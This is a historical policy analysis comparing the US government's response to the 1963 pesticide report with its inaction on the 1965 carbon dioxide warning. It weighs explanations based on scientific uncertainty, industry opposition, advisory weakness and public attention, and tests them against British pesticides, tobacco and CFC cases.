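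Other companies ridiculed Carson. In October 1962 Monsanto distributed 5,000 copies of "The Desolate Year", a parody of her opening chapter in which a country without pesticides succumbs to famine and disease. Robert White-Stevens of American Cyanamid said on national television that following Carson's teachings would mean a return to "the Dark Ages".

The companies also worked together through the National Agricultural Chemicals Association, which hired a public relations firm and spent more than $250,000, only about 0.025 percent of a year's retail pesticide sales in the mid-1960s. The association warned newspaper and magazine editors that favourable reviews might cost them advertising. It also helped to distribute "How to Answer Rachel Carson", a brochure from a magazine for county agents and farming teachers. The brochure claimed that DDT stored in human fat would disappear in 90 days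 if a person took in no more, but it actually takes years. The American Medical Association referred doctors who wanted to know about pesticide poisoning to the same trade association for an information kit. Carson thought it should have referred them to the medical literature.

Some of the material came from the government. A spokesman for the Department of Agriculture's research service first dismissed the book by saying that no housewife would buy the wormy apples of the days before pesticides. A month later the service announced that it shared Carson's concern about misuse. Krupke and colleagues report that the service was meanwhile secretly supplying information against Carson to the chemical manufacturers' and pest controllers' associations. Edward Knipling, the head of its insect research, circulated an eight-page internal memo defending insecticides, although his division was looking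 for alternatives.

Not all critics of *Silent Spring* were acting for the industry. Some ecologists who sympathised with Carson thought the book one-sided. In 1964, a reviewer checked 23 of its most striking examples and found the facts essentially correct but the selection biased. But when the zoologist Robert Rudd reached the same conclusions as Carson that year in a book for scientists, her opponents largely ignored it. They seem to have worried less about the argument than about how many people might read it.

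The campaign failed to silence Carson. *The New Yorker* ran the articles, and Houghton Mifflin published the book. According to Distillations' *Loud and Clear*, Robert Roland, who later headed the chemical manufacturers' association, said the industry had been wrong not to engage properly with Carson and the issues she raised. It is harder to tell whether the campaign changed anyone's mind. The Entomological Society of America compared surveys from 1962 and 1963 and found no change in the public's view of the need for insect control or insecticides. The finding is weak evidence about support for Carson, because she also wanted farmers to control insects.

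### The National Academy and Jamie Whitten

The industry had a quieter influence on the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. Several members of its committee on pesticides and wildlife had close ties to pesticide manufacturers or the Department of Agriculture. Such ties are common in technical fields and don't necessarily decide the result, but the committee's rule of unanimity allowed one determined supporter of pesticides to veto a sentence. Primack and von Hippel infer from its report that the committee thought spraying should continue where damage to wildlife was unavoidable, "no matter how great" the damage.

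The committee's chairman, I. L. Baldwin, then used its work against Carson. In his review of *Silent Spring* for *Science*, he referred readers to the Academy's reports, including one from his own committee, for a careful and judicious account. The Manufacturing Chemists' Association reprinted William Darby's even harsher review and distributed it with help from a nutrition foundation supported by 54 food and chemical companies. In December 1962, Carson asked an audience whether a scientific organisation speaks for science or for "the sustaining industry". The question was fair, but she never published evidence that funding had changed any researcher's results.

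Farm interests also had a powerful ally in Congress. Jamie Whitten, a Democrat from the cotton state of Mississippi, chaired the House subcommittee that wrote the Department of Agriculture's budget for most of the period from 1949 to 1992. In 1966 he published *That We May Live*, a defence of pesticides in reply to Carson. Department officials had to ask Whitten for money every year, so they had good reason not to antagonise him, even if he never mentioned pesticides to them.

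The Johnson administration's 1964 request for more pesticide money is a rough test of Whitten's influence, because his subcommittee could have refused to support it. Congress granted much of the research money but was less generous with money for regulation. This is consistent with having a chairman who favoured farmers, since farmers gained from new ways to kill insects and had little to gain from stricter registration. But the Senate also had a say in these sums, so they don't show that Whitten himself held regulation back.

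### What Frank Ikard told the oil industry

In November 1965 Frank Ikard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, described PSAC's pollution report, then three days old, to the institute's annual meeting. He said the report would "fan emotions, raise fears, and bring demand for action", and that there was still time to save people from the catastrophic consequences of pollution, "but time is running out". One of the report's most important predictions, he said, was that by 2000 carbon dioxide from coal, oil and natural gas would alter the Earth's heat balance enough "possibly to cause marked changes in climate".

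The historian Benjamin Franta found the speech in a Wyoming archive and brought it to public attention in *Early oil industry knowledge of CO2 and global warming* (2018). DeSmog's *'Time is Running Out,' American Petroleum Institute Chief Said in 1965 Speech* (2018) summarises the rest of his evidence. In 1954, geochemists at the California Institute of Technology told the American Petroleum Institute that fossil fuels had already raised carbon dioxide in the air by about 5 percent. The petroleum institute paid for their research, which produced thousands of measurements that nobody published. In 1959, the physicist Edward Teller warned oil executives at a conference in New York that burning their product would melt ice and raise sea levels. Franta concluded that the industry's leaders knew their products were causing a potentially dangerous build-up of carbon dioxide before Keeling published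 his measurements in 1960.

Ikard's speech is good evidence of what the industry knew, but some readings of it go too far. The interviewer in DeSmog's *In Their Own Words* (2021) takes Ikard's remark that the country would probably need a "nonpolluting" replacement for the petrol engine as a comment on greenhouse gases. Ikard was quoting a passage about engine pollution, which the White House had linked to smog. The phrase "time is running out" in his speech referred to pollution of every kind. Franta's *What Big Oil knew about climate change, in its own words* (2021) describes the industry's leaders as "privately informed" of the danger, but Ikard was passing on a report that the White House had just published and that newspapers across the country covered.

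Climate Files' *1965 API President "Meeting the Challenges of 1966"* shows that Ikard expected more federal involvement in pollution and urged his member companies to speak to the government with a single voice. He described warning President Johnson about the money and time that "false starts" could waste. This lobbying was aimed at the new air and water laws. Ikard relayed the climate forecast without disputing it.

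The institute next commissioned a review of air pollutants from its regular consultant, the Stanford Research Institute. Elmer Robinson and R. C. Robbins delivered it in 1968. According to the Center for International Environmental Law (CIEL), an advocacy group, the review covered six pollutants and went to the petroleum institute's committee on air and water. Inside Climate News' *CO2’s Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry’s Radar* quotes the review's judgment that carbon dioxide was the only air pollutant "proven to be of global importance to man's environment". Robinson and Robbins thought that significant warming by 2000 was almost certain if fuel use kept growing, and they recommended work on ways to control the emissions. Their 77-page supplement, *Sources, abundance, and fate of gaseous atmospheric pollutants*, followed in 1969.

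Most of what the 1968 review offered the oil companies was already available in government reports, since its section on carbon dioxide relied mostly on the appendix by Revelle's subpanel. Robinson also complained in a textbook that year that pollution experts were ignoring the gas. The review matters because the institute had asked for it, so after 1968 its officials could not say that the warning came only from outsiders.

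### No climate policy to block

The main objection to blaming the oil industry for the early inaction is that there was almost no climate policy for it to block between 1965 and the late 1970s. Oreskes and colleagues found that many officials discussed carbon dioxide in those years, but they usually proposed more monitoring or research, which the oil companies had no reason to fight. Some of the companies did such research themselves. In 1957, scientists at Humble Oil, later part of Exxon, published a study of fossil carbon in tree rings. They disagreed with Revelle about how long the ocean would hold carbon dioxide before returning it to the air, but this was an ordinary scientific disagreement in a journal.

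One reply is that the industry was ready to fight and officials knew it. CIEL's *Oil Industry Knowledge of and Responses to Carbon Risk* (2017), written in support of people bringing a human rights complaint against fossil fuel producers, traces the oil companies' organised work on air pollution to 1946, when the western companies set up a Smoke and Fumes Committee to study the Los Angeles smog and head off rules they thought unnecessary. When Arie Haagen-Smit, later a member of the 1965 panel, blamed the smog on cars and petrol, the committee paid the chemist Harold Johnston to review his theory. Johnston expected to disprove the theory but confirmed it, and he lost his consultancy. In 1954 the committee's secretary wrote a history of the industry's research that left out Johnston's result and stressed apparent errors in the theory.

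The industry would very probably have resisted a limit on carbon dioxide if anyone had proposed one in 1966. But to blame the industry for the fact that nobody did, one would need evidence that officials wanted a limit and gave up because they expected to lose. The officials who took the warning most seriously don't fit this description. Representative Daddario wanted an early warning system, and Moynihan wanted a worldwide monitoring network.

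The theory of few losers and many winners also fits carbon dioxide less well. A farmer could often replace DDT with another insecticide, so most of the cost of a ban fell on its makers. A serious limit on fossil fuels in the 1960s would have raised costs for almost everyone who drove a car or heated a house. Politicians had reason to fear those voters whatever the oil companies did. The people who would gain were even more scattered than the victims of pesticides, since many lived abroad or had not been born.

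By the late 1970s, the new Department of Energy had a conflict of interest at least partly like the Department of Agriculture's, because it ran the government's carbon dioxide research while the administration was promoting coal and synthetic fuels. But fear of oil shortages explains the administration's enthusiasm for coal at least as well as industry pressure does.

### When organised opposition began

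The first signs of a softer public line appeared in the early 1970s. In a 1971 conference paper, Robinson wrote that the simple conclusion that more carbon dioxide would bring significant warming and perhaps melt the ice caps did not seem justified. A year later the National Petroleum Council, a body of oil executives that advised the government, reported that it would take until at least 2000 to decide whether temperatures were rising significantly. Inside Climate News contrasts this with the blunt 1968 review. The later statements were more cautious, but many independent scientists were also unsure in 1971 and 1972, when the effect of particles was still in dispute.

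In 1977 the company scientist James Black told Exxon's managers that doubling carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably warm the Earth by 2 to 3°C. Two years later an internal study by Steve Knisely, a summer employee, found that keeping carbon dioxide below double its natural level would require leaving about 80 percent of recoverable fossil fuel in the ground. Exxon was then running a serious research program, partly because it hoped to have a say when governments limited emissions.

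Historians have usually dated organised disinformation about global warming to 1989. Some writers and industry representatives have therefore argued that companies bear little blame for inaction in the 1980s. In *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming*, Franta dates it to August 1980, when the American Petroleum Institute published a policy booklet called *Two Energy Futures*. Six months earlier, the engineer John Laurmann had told the institute's private climate task force to expect warming of 2.5°C by 2038, with major economic consequences, and 5°C by 2067, with "globally catastrophic effects". The booklet conceded that some scientists expected carbon dioxide to warm the world, but listed the astronomer Carl Sagan among others who were "more sanguine" because they saw a cooling effect that would counteract the warming.

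This misrepresented Sagan. He and two colleagues had written that people had cooled the Earth by about 1°C over thousands of years by clearing forests and spreading deserts. They estimated that another degree of cooling was possible by 2100, but only if people stripped or ruined nearly all the land, and even that would offset only part of the warming from fossil fuels. Franta, who has worked as a paid expert in climate lawsuits, is clearly right about the booklet's treatment of Sagan. He told DeSmog (2021) that the booklet contradicts the idea that the industry acted in good faith at the time and turned to disinformation only later.

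The booklet's effect on policy is less clear, because by the time it appeared, Congress had already passed the synthetic fuels law and President Carter had been calling for more coal for three years. Franta's better example of influence is the World Coal Study, which fossil fuel companies helped fund. Its director, Carroll Wilson, lobbied Carter in 1980 to have the seven largest Western economies triple their coal production by 1990. When told this was unrealistic, he asked for a doubling, which their governments adopted. But those governments already wanted to produce more coal, and there was still no proposal to limit emissions.

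Coordinated opposition to such limits began in 1988. That year an international oil industry association met at Total's Paris headquarters and created a working group on the greenhouse effect that included Exxon, Shell, BP and other companies. Its chairman, Duane LeVine of Exxon, feared that governments would soon restrict fossil fuels as they had just restricted ozone-damaging chemicals. Franta's *How the Most Important Fact of Global Warming Has Been Obscured* describes a strategy paper by LeVine that the group sent to dozens of oil companies in 1990. In it, LeVine advised them to stress scientific uncertainty, call for more research and present controls as prohibitively expensive. In 1989 fossil fuel companies had also formed the Global Climate Coalition, which spent the 1990s disputing the science and lobbying against climate treaties.

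Organised public deception on climate can therefore reasonably be dated to 1980, and an organised campaign against climate policy to 1988–90. The campaign began when governments first seemed likely to impose limits, as the theory would predict. Academics had already made many of the arguments LeVine used. Franta himself notes that Schelling, Nordhaus and others recommended adapting to climate change over replacing fossil fuels in the 1970s and early 1980s, whether or not they meant to help the industry.

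The explanation thus fits pesticides from the start, but it is a poor fit for carbon dioxide before 1980 and a good one after 1988. Laurmann's 1979 calculations give an idea of how much this timing matters. He estimated how high carbon dioxide would rise if the world began replacing fossil fuels at once, or after one, two or three decades. Because new energy sources spread slowly, each delay raised the lowest peak the world could still achieve. The warming figures assume 3°C for each doubling from 280 ppm. Franta gives the last three, and the first is added here on the same basis.

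| Replacement begins | Lowest achievable peak, ppm | Eventual warming, °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 400 | 1.5 |
| 1989 | 470 | 2.3 |
| 1999 | 540 | 2.9 |
| 2009 | 650 | 3.7 |

On these estimates, the decade before the campaign added 70 ppm to the lowest achievable peak, and the two decades after it began added 180 ppm. The oil industry cannot be held responsible for all of the 180 ppm, because governments might have delayed anyway. But most of the avoidable harm in Laurmann's projection came after the companies organised to prevent limits.

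## The view that a president's advisory committee is too weak a channel

The 1965 report led to no proposal to limit carbon dioxide, so oil companies had no limit to block. One explanation for the lack of a proposal is that PSAC was too weak a channel. It could advise the president but not order anyone to act, and it had no duty to return to a subject. On this view, a much stronger appendix from Revelle's subpanel would have had the same result.

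This explanation combines several complaints about advisory committees. Some fit the pesticide case at least as well as the carbon dioxide case, which weakens the explanation because the government acted on pesticides.

### Advice that nobody had to answer

Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, later said in a talk quoted in *Donald Hornig 1920-2013* (Pielke, 2013) that neither his post nor PSAC had "any statutory authority". A president did not have to ask for advice. The historian Zuoyue Wang notes in *Science under the Trump Administration in Historical Perspective, Part I* (2018) that Ronald Reagan launched his "Star Wars" missile defence program in 1983 without consulting the White House Science Council. One of its members, the physicist John Bardeen, resigned in protest.

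The reports of the President's Science Advisory Committee therefore had only as much force as the president gave them. Kennedy had asked the agencies to "implement" the pesticide recommendations, while Johnson asked them only to "consider" those of 1965 and set no date for a reply. In the same statement, printed at the front of the report, Johnson gave "highest priority of all" to increasing the number and quality of scientists and engineers working on pollution, so a department could partly satisfy him by paying for fellowships.

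A panel also disbands once it has reported. In *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, Primack and von Hippel give the example of a planned supersonic airliner. NASA stressed in a 1960 report that the plane's engines should make as little noise as possible at takeoff and landing, but officials had forgotten this by the time they chose them. The pesticide panel tried to prevent something similar. In 1963 the President's Science Advisory Committee called the government's coordinating bodies inadequate and wanted someone to review spraying, monitor residues and hear appeals "on a continuing basis".

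The 1965 panel had weaker ties to the permanent committee than the pesticide panel did. Three of the pesticide panel's nine members sat on PSAC, but none of the fourteen members of Tukey's panel was listed as a PSAC member when the report came out. Colin MacLeod, who had chaired the pesticide panel, provided some continuity by supervising the 1965 study as deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology.

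However, the scientists did not forget the warning. Primack and von Hippel describe an inner circle of a few hundred advisers who served on several committees at once and kept one another informed. Tukey, Revelle and Smagorinsky all worked on later reports that repeated it, but no official had to respond.

### A committee that followed the public

Primack and von Hippel argue that the advisory system mostly followed other people's lead, and they quote a 1969 report by a National Academy of Sciences panel under Harvey Brooks, Harvard's dean of engineering. The panel said that presidential advisers usually became involved once a subject had reached "near-crisis proportions" or had caught the imagination of someone like Rachel Carson. It also said that their reports often repeated other people's work or came too late to have much effect on the technology.

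This describes pesticides fairly well but carbon dioxide poorly. No best-seller had drawn public attention to the gas, yet the Task Force on Environmental Pollution, which became the 1965 panel, mentioned it in the opening sentence of its report in November 1964. The advisers were well ahead of the public on this subject, so few people were waiting for their advice. Brooks's panel had also complained of reports "without a recipient other than the public at large". The carbon dioxide appendix barely reached even the public, since much of the press coverage was about junked cars and taxes on polluters.

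In *When Outsiders Can Be Effective*, another chapter of their 1974 book, Primack and von Hippel say it greatly helped scientists outside the government to win hard fights if people could see a danger to themselves. Most people had ignored the long technical argument over missile defence until the Johnson administration decided to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities. Protests forced the Nixon administration to move them to North Dakota. Similarly, William Shurcliff turned people against the supersonic airliner by pointing out that each flight across the country would annoy everyone in a strip about fifty miles wide. Nobody could show people in the same way who would be affected by carbon dioxide, because its effects would be global, uncertain in size and several decades away.

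DDT was banned even though, as Primack and von Hippel concede, its danger to humans was unclear to the general public and its opponents were mostly scientists and "birdwatchers". These opponents made progress in courts and at official hearings. The Environmental Defense Fund first sued over local spraying on Long Island and in western Michigan. The courts eventually refused to take jurisdiction, but the evidence persuaded local officials to stop using DDT. Only half a dozen scientists organised the whole campaign, and more than a hundred expert witnesses testified. At the federal hearings of 1971–72 the examiner decided against them, but Ruckelshaus found their case persuasive and went ahead with the ban. People worried about carbon dioxide could not use the same method, because fuel had no federal registration that they could challenge on climate grounds.

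### "Platitudinous consensus"

Brooks thought the greatest occupational hazard of advisory committees was "platitudinous consensus". Primack and von Hippel say this happens because officials have too little time to understand a technical dispute, which puts committee members under strong pressure to settle their differences and present a single view. Officials also tend to choose advisers whose politics resemble their own. Anne Cahn found that, with very few exceptions, the only presidential advisers on missile defence who supported deploying it also advised the Defense Department.

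The pesticide report is a poor example of this hazard, since its panel openly disagreed with the Department of Agriculture.

The 1965 report fits the complaint better. Only six of its 23 pages of recommendations deal with actions against pollution, while thirteen cover measurement, development, research and training, which a panel of scientists can easily agree the country needs more of.

Revelle's subpanel, however, was not timid. It made specific forecasts and raised the idea of using reflecting particles. The need for consensus would explain why it gave no advice on fuel only if some member had wanted to give it and had backed down for the sake of agreement. A simpler explanation is that the subpanel was uncertain how large the warming would be.

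### Carbon dioxide among the sewers

Another complaint is that the 1965 report covered so many kinds of pollution that readers could miss the one with the largest consequences. Its table of contents shows how much space each of the eleven subpanels received.

| Subpanel's subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Better pest control | 66 |
| Effects on living things other than people | 35 |
| Carbon dioxide | 23 |
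| Solid wastes | 23 |
| Aquatic blooms | 19 |
| Soil contamination | 17 |
| Effects on human health | 11 |
| Combined sewers | 11 |
| Surveillance of pollution | 9 |
| Agricultural wastes | 3 |
| Effects of chlorinating wastes | 2 |

By this measure carbon dioxide did well, taking up more than a tenth of the subpanels' 219 pages and tying for third place. It was much less prominent in the main text, which most busy officials who read the report would have started with. The introduction mentions carbon dioxide in the same sentence as lead and then moves on to soils, fish, shellfish, insects and penguins. The panel's membership may have contributed to this. Only one of its fourteen members, Revelle, also served on the carbon dioxide subpanel, whereas four served on the one for solid wastes. Martin Alexander, a soil scientist, chaired three subpanels.

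The report's breadth was also useful. *Saturday November 6 1965* (The 60s at 50, 2015) quotes a 2009 reference work that credits the panel with covering the concerns that dominated environmental policy for the rest of the century. A separate report on carbon dioxide would have been easier to find, but anyone with a reason to look could find the forecast in the broader report, as Frank Ikard of the American Petroleum Institute did within three days.

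The Charney report of 1979 is a rough test of how much the 1965 report's breadth mattered. It dealt only with carbon dioxide and climate, yet no limit on emissions followed. The range of subjects in the 1965 report may have drawn some attention away from the carbon dioxide warning, but a narrower report probably would not have led to a policy either.

### Who was supposed to act

The 1965 panel gave organisation its own nine-page appendix, "Organizational Questions", and wrote two pages of recommendations on coordination and systems studies. In the introduction, the panel argued that the federal government had to lead because pollution crosses state lines and because the government owned vast lands and ran large enterprises that could themselves pollute.

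This is a good argument for federal control of a river that runs through several states, but carbon dioxide also crosses national borders, as the panel recognised.

In 1963 the pesticide panel could direct most of its advice to bodies that already had the power to carry it out, such as the FDA or Congress. A federal agency could also act on some of the carbon dioxide advice by supporting the measurements. But no department had the job of deciding how much carbon dioxide was too much.

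The EPA, created in 1970, was a stronger body than an advisory committee. The Ash Council, which advised Nixon on reorganising the government, had considered a small standard-setting unit, possibly inside the president's office, but preferred an independent agency with wider duties. Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, shows how Congress and the courts then pushed the new agency to act against future harm as well as existing pollution. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that regulators "are not limited to scientific fact, to 95% certainties".

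This power drew the EPA into constant disputes over its evidence. Critics attacked it for studies without proper controls and for how it estimated human risks from animal tests. PSAC had rarely faced such attacks, partly because its opinions did not directly cost anyone money.

The EPA had legal powers, a staff of scientists and a court's permission to act before the evidence was complete, but it did not formally find that greenhouse gases endanger the public until 2009, thirty-nine years after its founding. If a weak channel were the main reason for inaction on carbon dioxide, the EPA should have made a large difference much sooner.

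### Wiesner, Hornig and their presidents

PSAC relied on the president's goodwill, so its influence may have depended largely on how well its chairman got on with him. Jerome Wiesner seems to have been in a strong position. Kennedy had recruited him, and Primack and von Hippel report that the president took an interest in the pesticide panel's progress. When Wiesner defended his office's budget before the Senate in 1963, he singled out the pesticide report as an example of its work.

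Hornig had a harder time. Kennedy chose him fifteen days before the assassination, so Johnson inherited him. "I was never on easy personal terms," Hornig told *Science* in 1969, according to Brown Alumni Magazine's *The Citizen Scientist* (2013). He described a gap in attitude between a Texas rancher and an Ivy League professor. Wang adds that the Vietnam War strained relations between scientists and the administration.

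The contrast is less sharp than it appears. *Science and Technology for Every Man, Woman, and Child* (Hamblin, 2010), a review that covers Wang's book on PSAC, describes a steady decline in the committee's influence that began under Kennedy and grew worse under Johnson. PSAC's members thought Kennedy's manned space flight program was a colossal misuse of resources, but he went ahead with it. Hornig was also at least as interested in the environment as Wiesner, since Brown Alumni Magazine counts him among the early scientists who argued for protecting it.

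A bigger problem for this explanation is that most of the pesticide report's early successes came between April and July 1964, under Johnson and Hornig. Hornig served from 1964 to 1969, according to the Center for Science and Technology Policy Research. The work had begun with Kennedy's order and Wiesner's support, but it continued despite Johnson's distant relationship with Hornig.

The Vietnam War does not fit the timing very well either. The first American combat troops had landed only eight months before the 1965 report came out, and the worst of the quarrel with scientists came later. The war may have made it harder for Hornig to press for action in 1967 or 1968, but it hardly explains why Johnson's statement in November 1965 left out carbon dioxide.

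In *Scientific Advice And Presidential Choice*, McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to both presidents, saw "no visible advance" since 1945 in presidents' ability to find and use scientific advice. If he was right, a better adviser would have helped only a little.

### The same channel with a best-seller behind it

The pesticide report is the most obvious evidence against this explanation. It came from the same committee as the 1965 report, went to the same office and had no more legal force, but departments and Congress began to act on it within months.

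Defenders of the explanation can answer that PSAC did not move the departments by itself. *Silent Spring* had topped the best-seller lists, according to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Scientist as Messenger*. Ribicoff's Senate hearings were also under way, so a department that ignored the panel's recommendations would soon have had to explain itself in public. Johnson asked departments to report back on the 1965 recommendations, but there was no comparable pressure on carbon dioxide.

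This answer is convincing, but it changes the claim. A president's committee could be effective when others were pushing in the same direction, so its weakness alone cannot explain why one warning succeeded and the other did not. The two cases differed in public pressure and in what the panels requested. The pesticide panel asked for changes to existing laws and agencies, while Revelle's subpanel asked for measurements and research and did not ask anyone to burn less fuel. A stronger committee would have delivered the same request for measurements and research.

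### A source of doubt about technology

In Wang (2007), *Living in the shadow of Sputnik*, he values PSAC for its advice about the limits of technology rather than for the policies it won. He argues that this was its most important advice, given at a time when other scientists and officials were promising too much. One of his examples is a nuclear-powered bomber, an impractical project that cost $1 billion. Hamblin, borrowing Wang's term, calls this attitude "technological skepticism". It suited Eisenhower, who distrusted large defence budgets, much better than it suited his successors. Hamblin thinks this skepticism also helps to explain why Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, after its members had opposed his missile defence plans.

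The pesticide report belongs to this tradition because in it outside scientists told the president that a technology did less good and more harm than an enthusiastic department believed. The carbon dioxide appendix fits less well. It expressed doubt that the atmosphere could safely absorb the waste from fossil fuels, but the only remedy it proposed exploring was another enormous technical project.

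Sceptical advice is also most useful when a president has a decision to make. Eisenhower could refuse to pay for a bomber, and Kennedy could tell his departments to change how they approved and sprayed pesticides. In November 1965 Johnson had no carbon dioxide program to cancel, and the only new work his advisers had proposed was more research.

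## The explanations tested against each other and against other early warnings

The rival explanations differ over which of five factors mattered: whether the advice recommended action, whether it met opposition, whether the public cared, whether substitutes existed, and whether one government could solve the problem alone. The pesticide report and the carbon dioxide part of the 1965 report differ on all five.

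| | Pesticides, 1963 | Carbon dioxide, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the advice ask for action? | Yes, including new laws and an eventual end to persistent pesticides | Only measurement, research and a study of ways to offset the warming |
| Did anyone oppose it? | Yes, chemical companies and much of the Department of Agriculture | Hardly anyone, since nobody had proposed a limit |
| Did the public care? | Yes, after *Silent Spring* | Little, despite newspaper coverage |
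| Did substitutes exist? | Often, though some were more poisonous to people | Nuclear power for some electricity, but little for most other uses |
| Could one government solve it alone? | Mostly, within its own borders | No |

### What each explanation predicts

If governments hold back because the evidence is poor, they would be expected to pay for research and then act once the evidence improves. This explanation fits the response to carbon dioxide in 1965 fairly well. It fits the response to pesticides less well, because the government tightened registration while long-term harm to people was still unproven. It also fails after the Charney report of 1979, since Congress subsidised synthetic fuels the next year.

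If industry is the main obstacle, delay should be worst where companies are best organised against a proposal. The opposite happened with these two reports, since the pesticide makers fought hard and still lost several early disputes. Industry opposition explains the timing within each case better than the difference between them.

If a president's committee is too weak a channel, both reports should have failed, and only one did.

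Public attention does predict the right order, but it was partly a product of the government's response. Gunter (1994), in *Environmental Controversies, News Media, and the State*, analysed how the *New York Times* covered pesticides from mid-1962 through 1964 and found that officials' statements and actions mostly reinforced Carson's concerns. Some officials even seemed to be deliberately keeping the subject in the news. Using the press coverage of 1963 to explain why the government acted is therefore partly circular.

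### Why two cases cannot isolate a cause

A historian needs two cases that are alike in nearly everything else to show that one factor made the difference. The pesticide report and the carbon dioxide warning differ on all five points. Opposition can be set aside for now, because only the pesticide report had opponents and it still got results. The other four points all favoured the pesticide report.

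The two cases cannot show which of those four conditions a government needs before it acts, because pesticides met all four and carbon dioxide met none. Any one condition, or any combination of them, would fit both reports, which leaves 15 possible explanations (2⁴ − 1). Evidence for singling out public attention or the lack of substitutes as the cause must come from outside these two cases.

The conditions also affect one another. Perhaps Revelle's subpanel did not ask for cuts in fuel use because it knew of nothing to replace coal and oil. Without such a request, the oil companies had nothing to oppose and newspapers had no dispute to report. If so, the lack of a known replacement produced three of the other differences.

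Even closely matched cases may not reveal a single cause. Gillespie, Eva and Johnston (1979), in *Carcinogenic Risk Assessment in the United States and Great Britain*, asked why American authorities judged aldrin and dieldrin carcinogenic when British authorities, with the same evidence, did not. They found several factors that reinforced one another, including uncertain evidence and different standards for calling something a carcinogen. In the United States, Shell was contesting the case against dieldrin by arguing that mice were unsuitable for cancer research. The Environmental Law Reporter (1974) warned that a victory for Shell might bring back numerous chemicals that the government had banned because of tests on mice.

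Further cases can help if each separates two conditions that came together in 1963.

### Britain, cigarettes and the ozone layer

British policy on persistent pesticides separates the effect of *Silent Spring* from the effect of a specific, practical request. In June 1961, a year before Carson's articles appeared, the Ministry of Agriculture and various organisations agreed to end the use of aldrin, dieldrin and heptachlor on seed, except against one pest of autumn-sown wheat. The Research Study Group on Toxic Chemicals in Agriculture and Food Storage (1961), an official inquiry, reported that investigators had traced widespread bird deaths to such seed dressings. It expected farmers to return to an older insecticide, BHC, for spring-sown corn. In March 1964, only about a month after receiving the advice of a committee under Sir James Cook, the agriculture minister, Christopher Soames, announced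 that fertilisers, garden products and sheep dips containing aldrin or dieldrin would also be withdrawn. According to Hansard (1964), the committee had found no serious immediate hazard to people, and the manufacturers told Soames that they "disagree strongly" with its science, but they still cooperated.

Britain therefore did not need Carson's book to act, but Evans credits public opinion, along with conservation bodies and some politicians, with the restrictions that took effect in 1962. The government also acted without a new law, which later proved a weakness because the limits were voluntary. Newton (1984), in *Uses and effects on bird populations of organochlorine pesticides*, reports that some farmers were still dipping sheep in dieldrin in 1980. DDT also stayed in wide use. Of 81 growers of cabbages and related crops interviewed in Lincolnshire in 1978, all but three used it. Cramp,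 Campbell and colleagues (1967), in *The Sixth Report of the Joint Committee*, wanted legal backing for the controls, but the government told Parliament the next year that it had no evidence the voluntary ones were failing (Hansard, 1968). The voluntary controls worked reasonably well for some birds. As farmers used less aldrin and dieldrin, the peregrine falcon recovered from 44 percent of its 1930s numbers in 1963 to 88 percent in 1981.

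Briejèr (1964) wrote in *Het gebruik van bestrijdingsmiddelen*, a Dutch translation of the pesticide report, that Dutch law already gave officials all the powers they needed but that monitoring was wholly inadequate. C. J. Briejèr was a campaigner who had corresponded with Carson, so his verdict is hardly neutral. Still, the contrast with Britain, where limits came early despite weak legal powers, counts against the view that legal authority was decisive.

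The American report on smoking helps distinguish the effect of uncertain evidence from that of organised opposition. On 11 January 1964 the Surgeon General, Luther Terry, published the findings of ten outside experts, who concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. They called for "appropriate remedial action" but left others to decide what that should be. In June the Federal Trade Commission ordered a strong warning on packets and in advertisements. In 1965 Congress replaced this with a milder label, which said that smoking "may be hazardous". It also barred the commission until 1969 from requiring warnings in advertisements. Cigarette advertisements continued on radio and television until January 1971. The share of adults who smoked fell slowly, from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 25 percent in 1990.

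The tobacco industry's influence explains the mild cigarette warning label of 1965 much better than scientific uncertainty or the need for international agreement does. Congress could not plausibly say that it was waiting for better evidence, and it did not need other countries' help. But industry was not the only obstacle, since more than four in ten adults smoked and many of them could vote. Politicians considering limits on petrol or heating oil would also have worried about losing votes.

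The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) helps distinguish the effect of having to act alone from the effect of lacking substitutes. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any such loss. The United States nevertheless banned most CFC sprays in 1978, although every other country's emissions also reached the ozone layer. Spray makers could switch to other propellants or pumps. The ban did not cover refrigerators and air conditioners, which had no ready replacement for CFCs. The Environmental Protection Agency suggested limits on the remaining uses in 1980 but did not pursue them.

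In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The next year DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, accepted the idea of international limits and said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, committing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to end that use. Slides from CHE (2013), a health and environment network, credit action on CFCs from 1987 with preventing 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract.

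Comparing sprays with refrigerators is more useful than comparing pesticides with carbon dioxide, because sprays and refrigerators involved the same gases, the same science and many of the same companies. The comparison is still imperfect, because consumers could easily give up spray cans, and some already had.

### Which combinations survive

The table scores six decisions on the four conditions. Some of the scores are debatable, particularly for smoking. Smokers could stop at no financial cost, but nothing on sale in 1964 would have replaced cigarettes for most of them.

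| Decision | Specific request | Public attention | Ready substitute | One government enough | Early action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pesticide rules, 1963–64 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British seed dressings, 1961 | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US cigarettes, 1964–65 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Weak |
| US CFC sprays, 1974–78 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| US CFC refrigerants, 1980 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
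| Carbon dioxide, 1965 | No | No | No | No | No |

The ban on CFC sprays rules out all eight combinations in which one government must be able to solve the problem alone, leaving seven. In 1980, refrigerants had both a specific request and public attention, but no limit followed. That rules out three more combinations: a specific request alone, public attention alone, and the two together. The remaining four all include a ready substitute. If Britain had too little public attention in 1961 to count, only two remain: a substitute alone and a substitute with a specific request.

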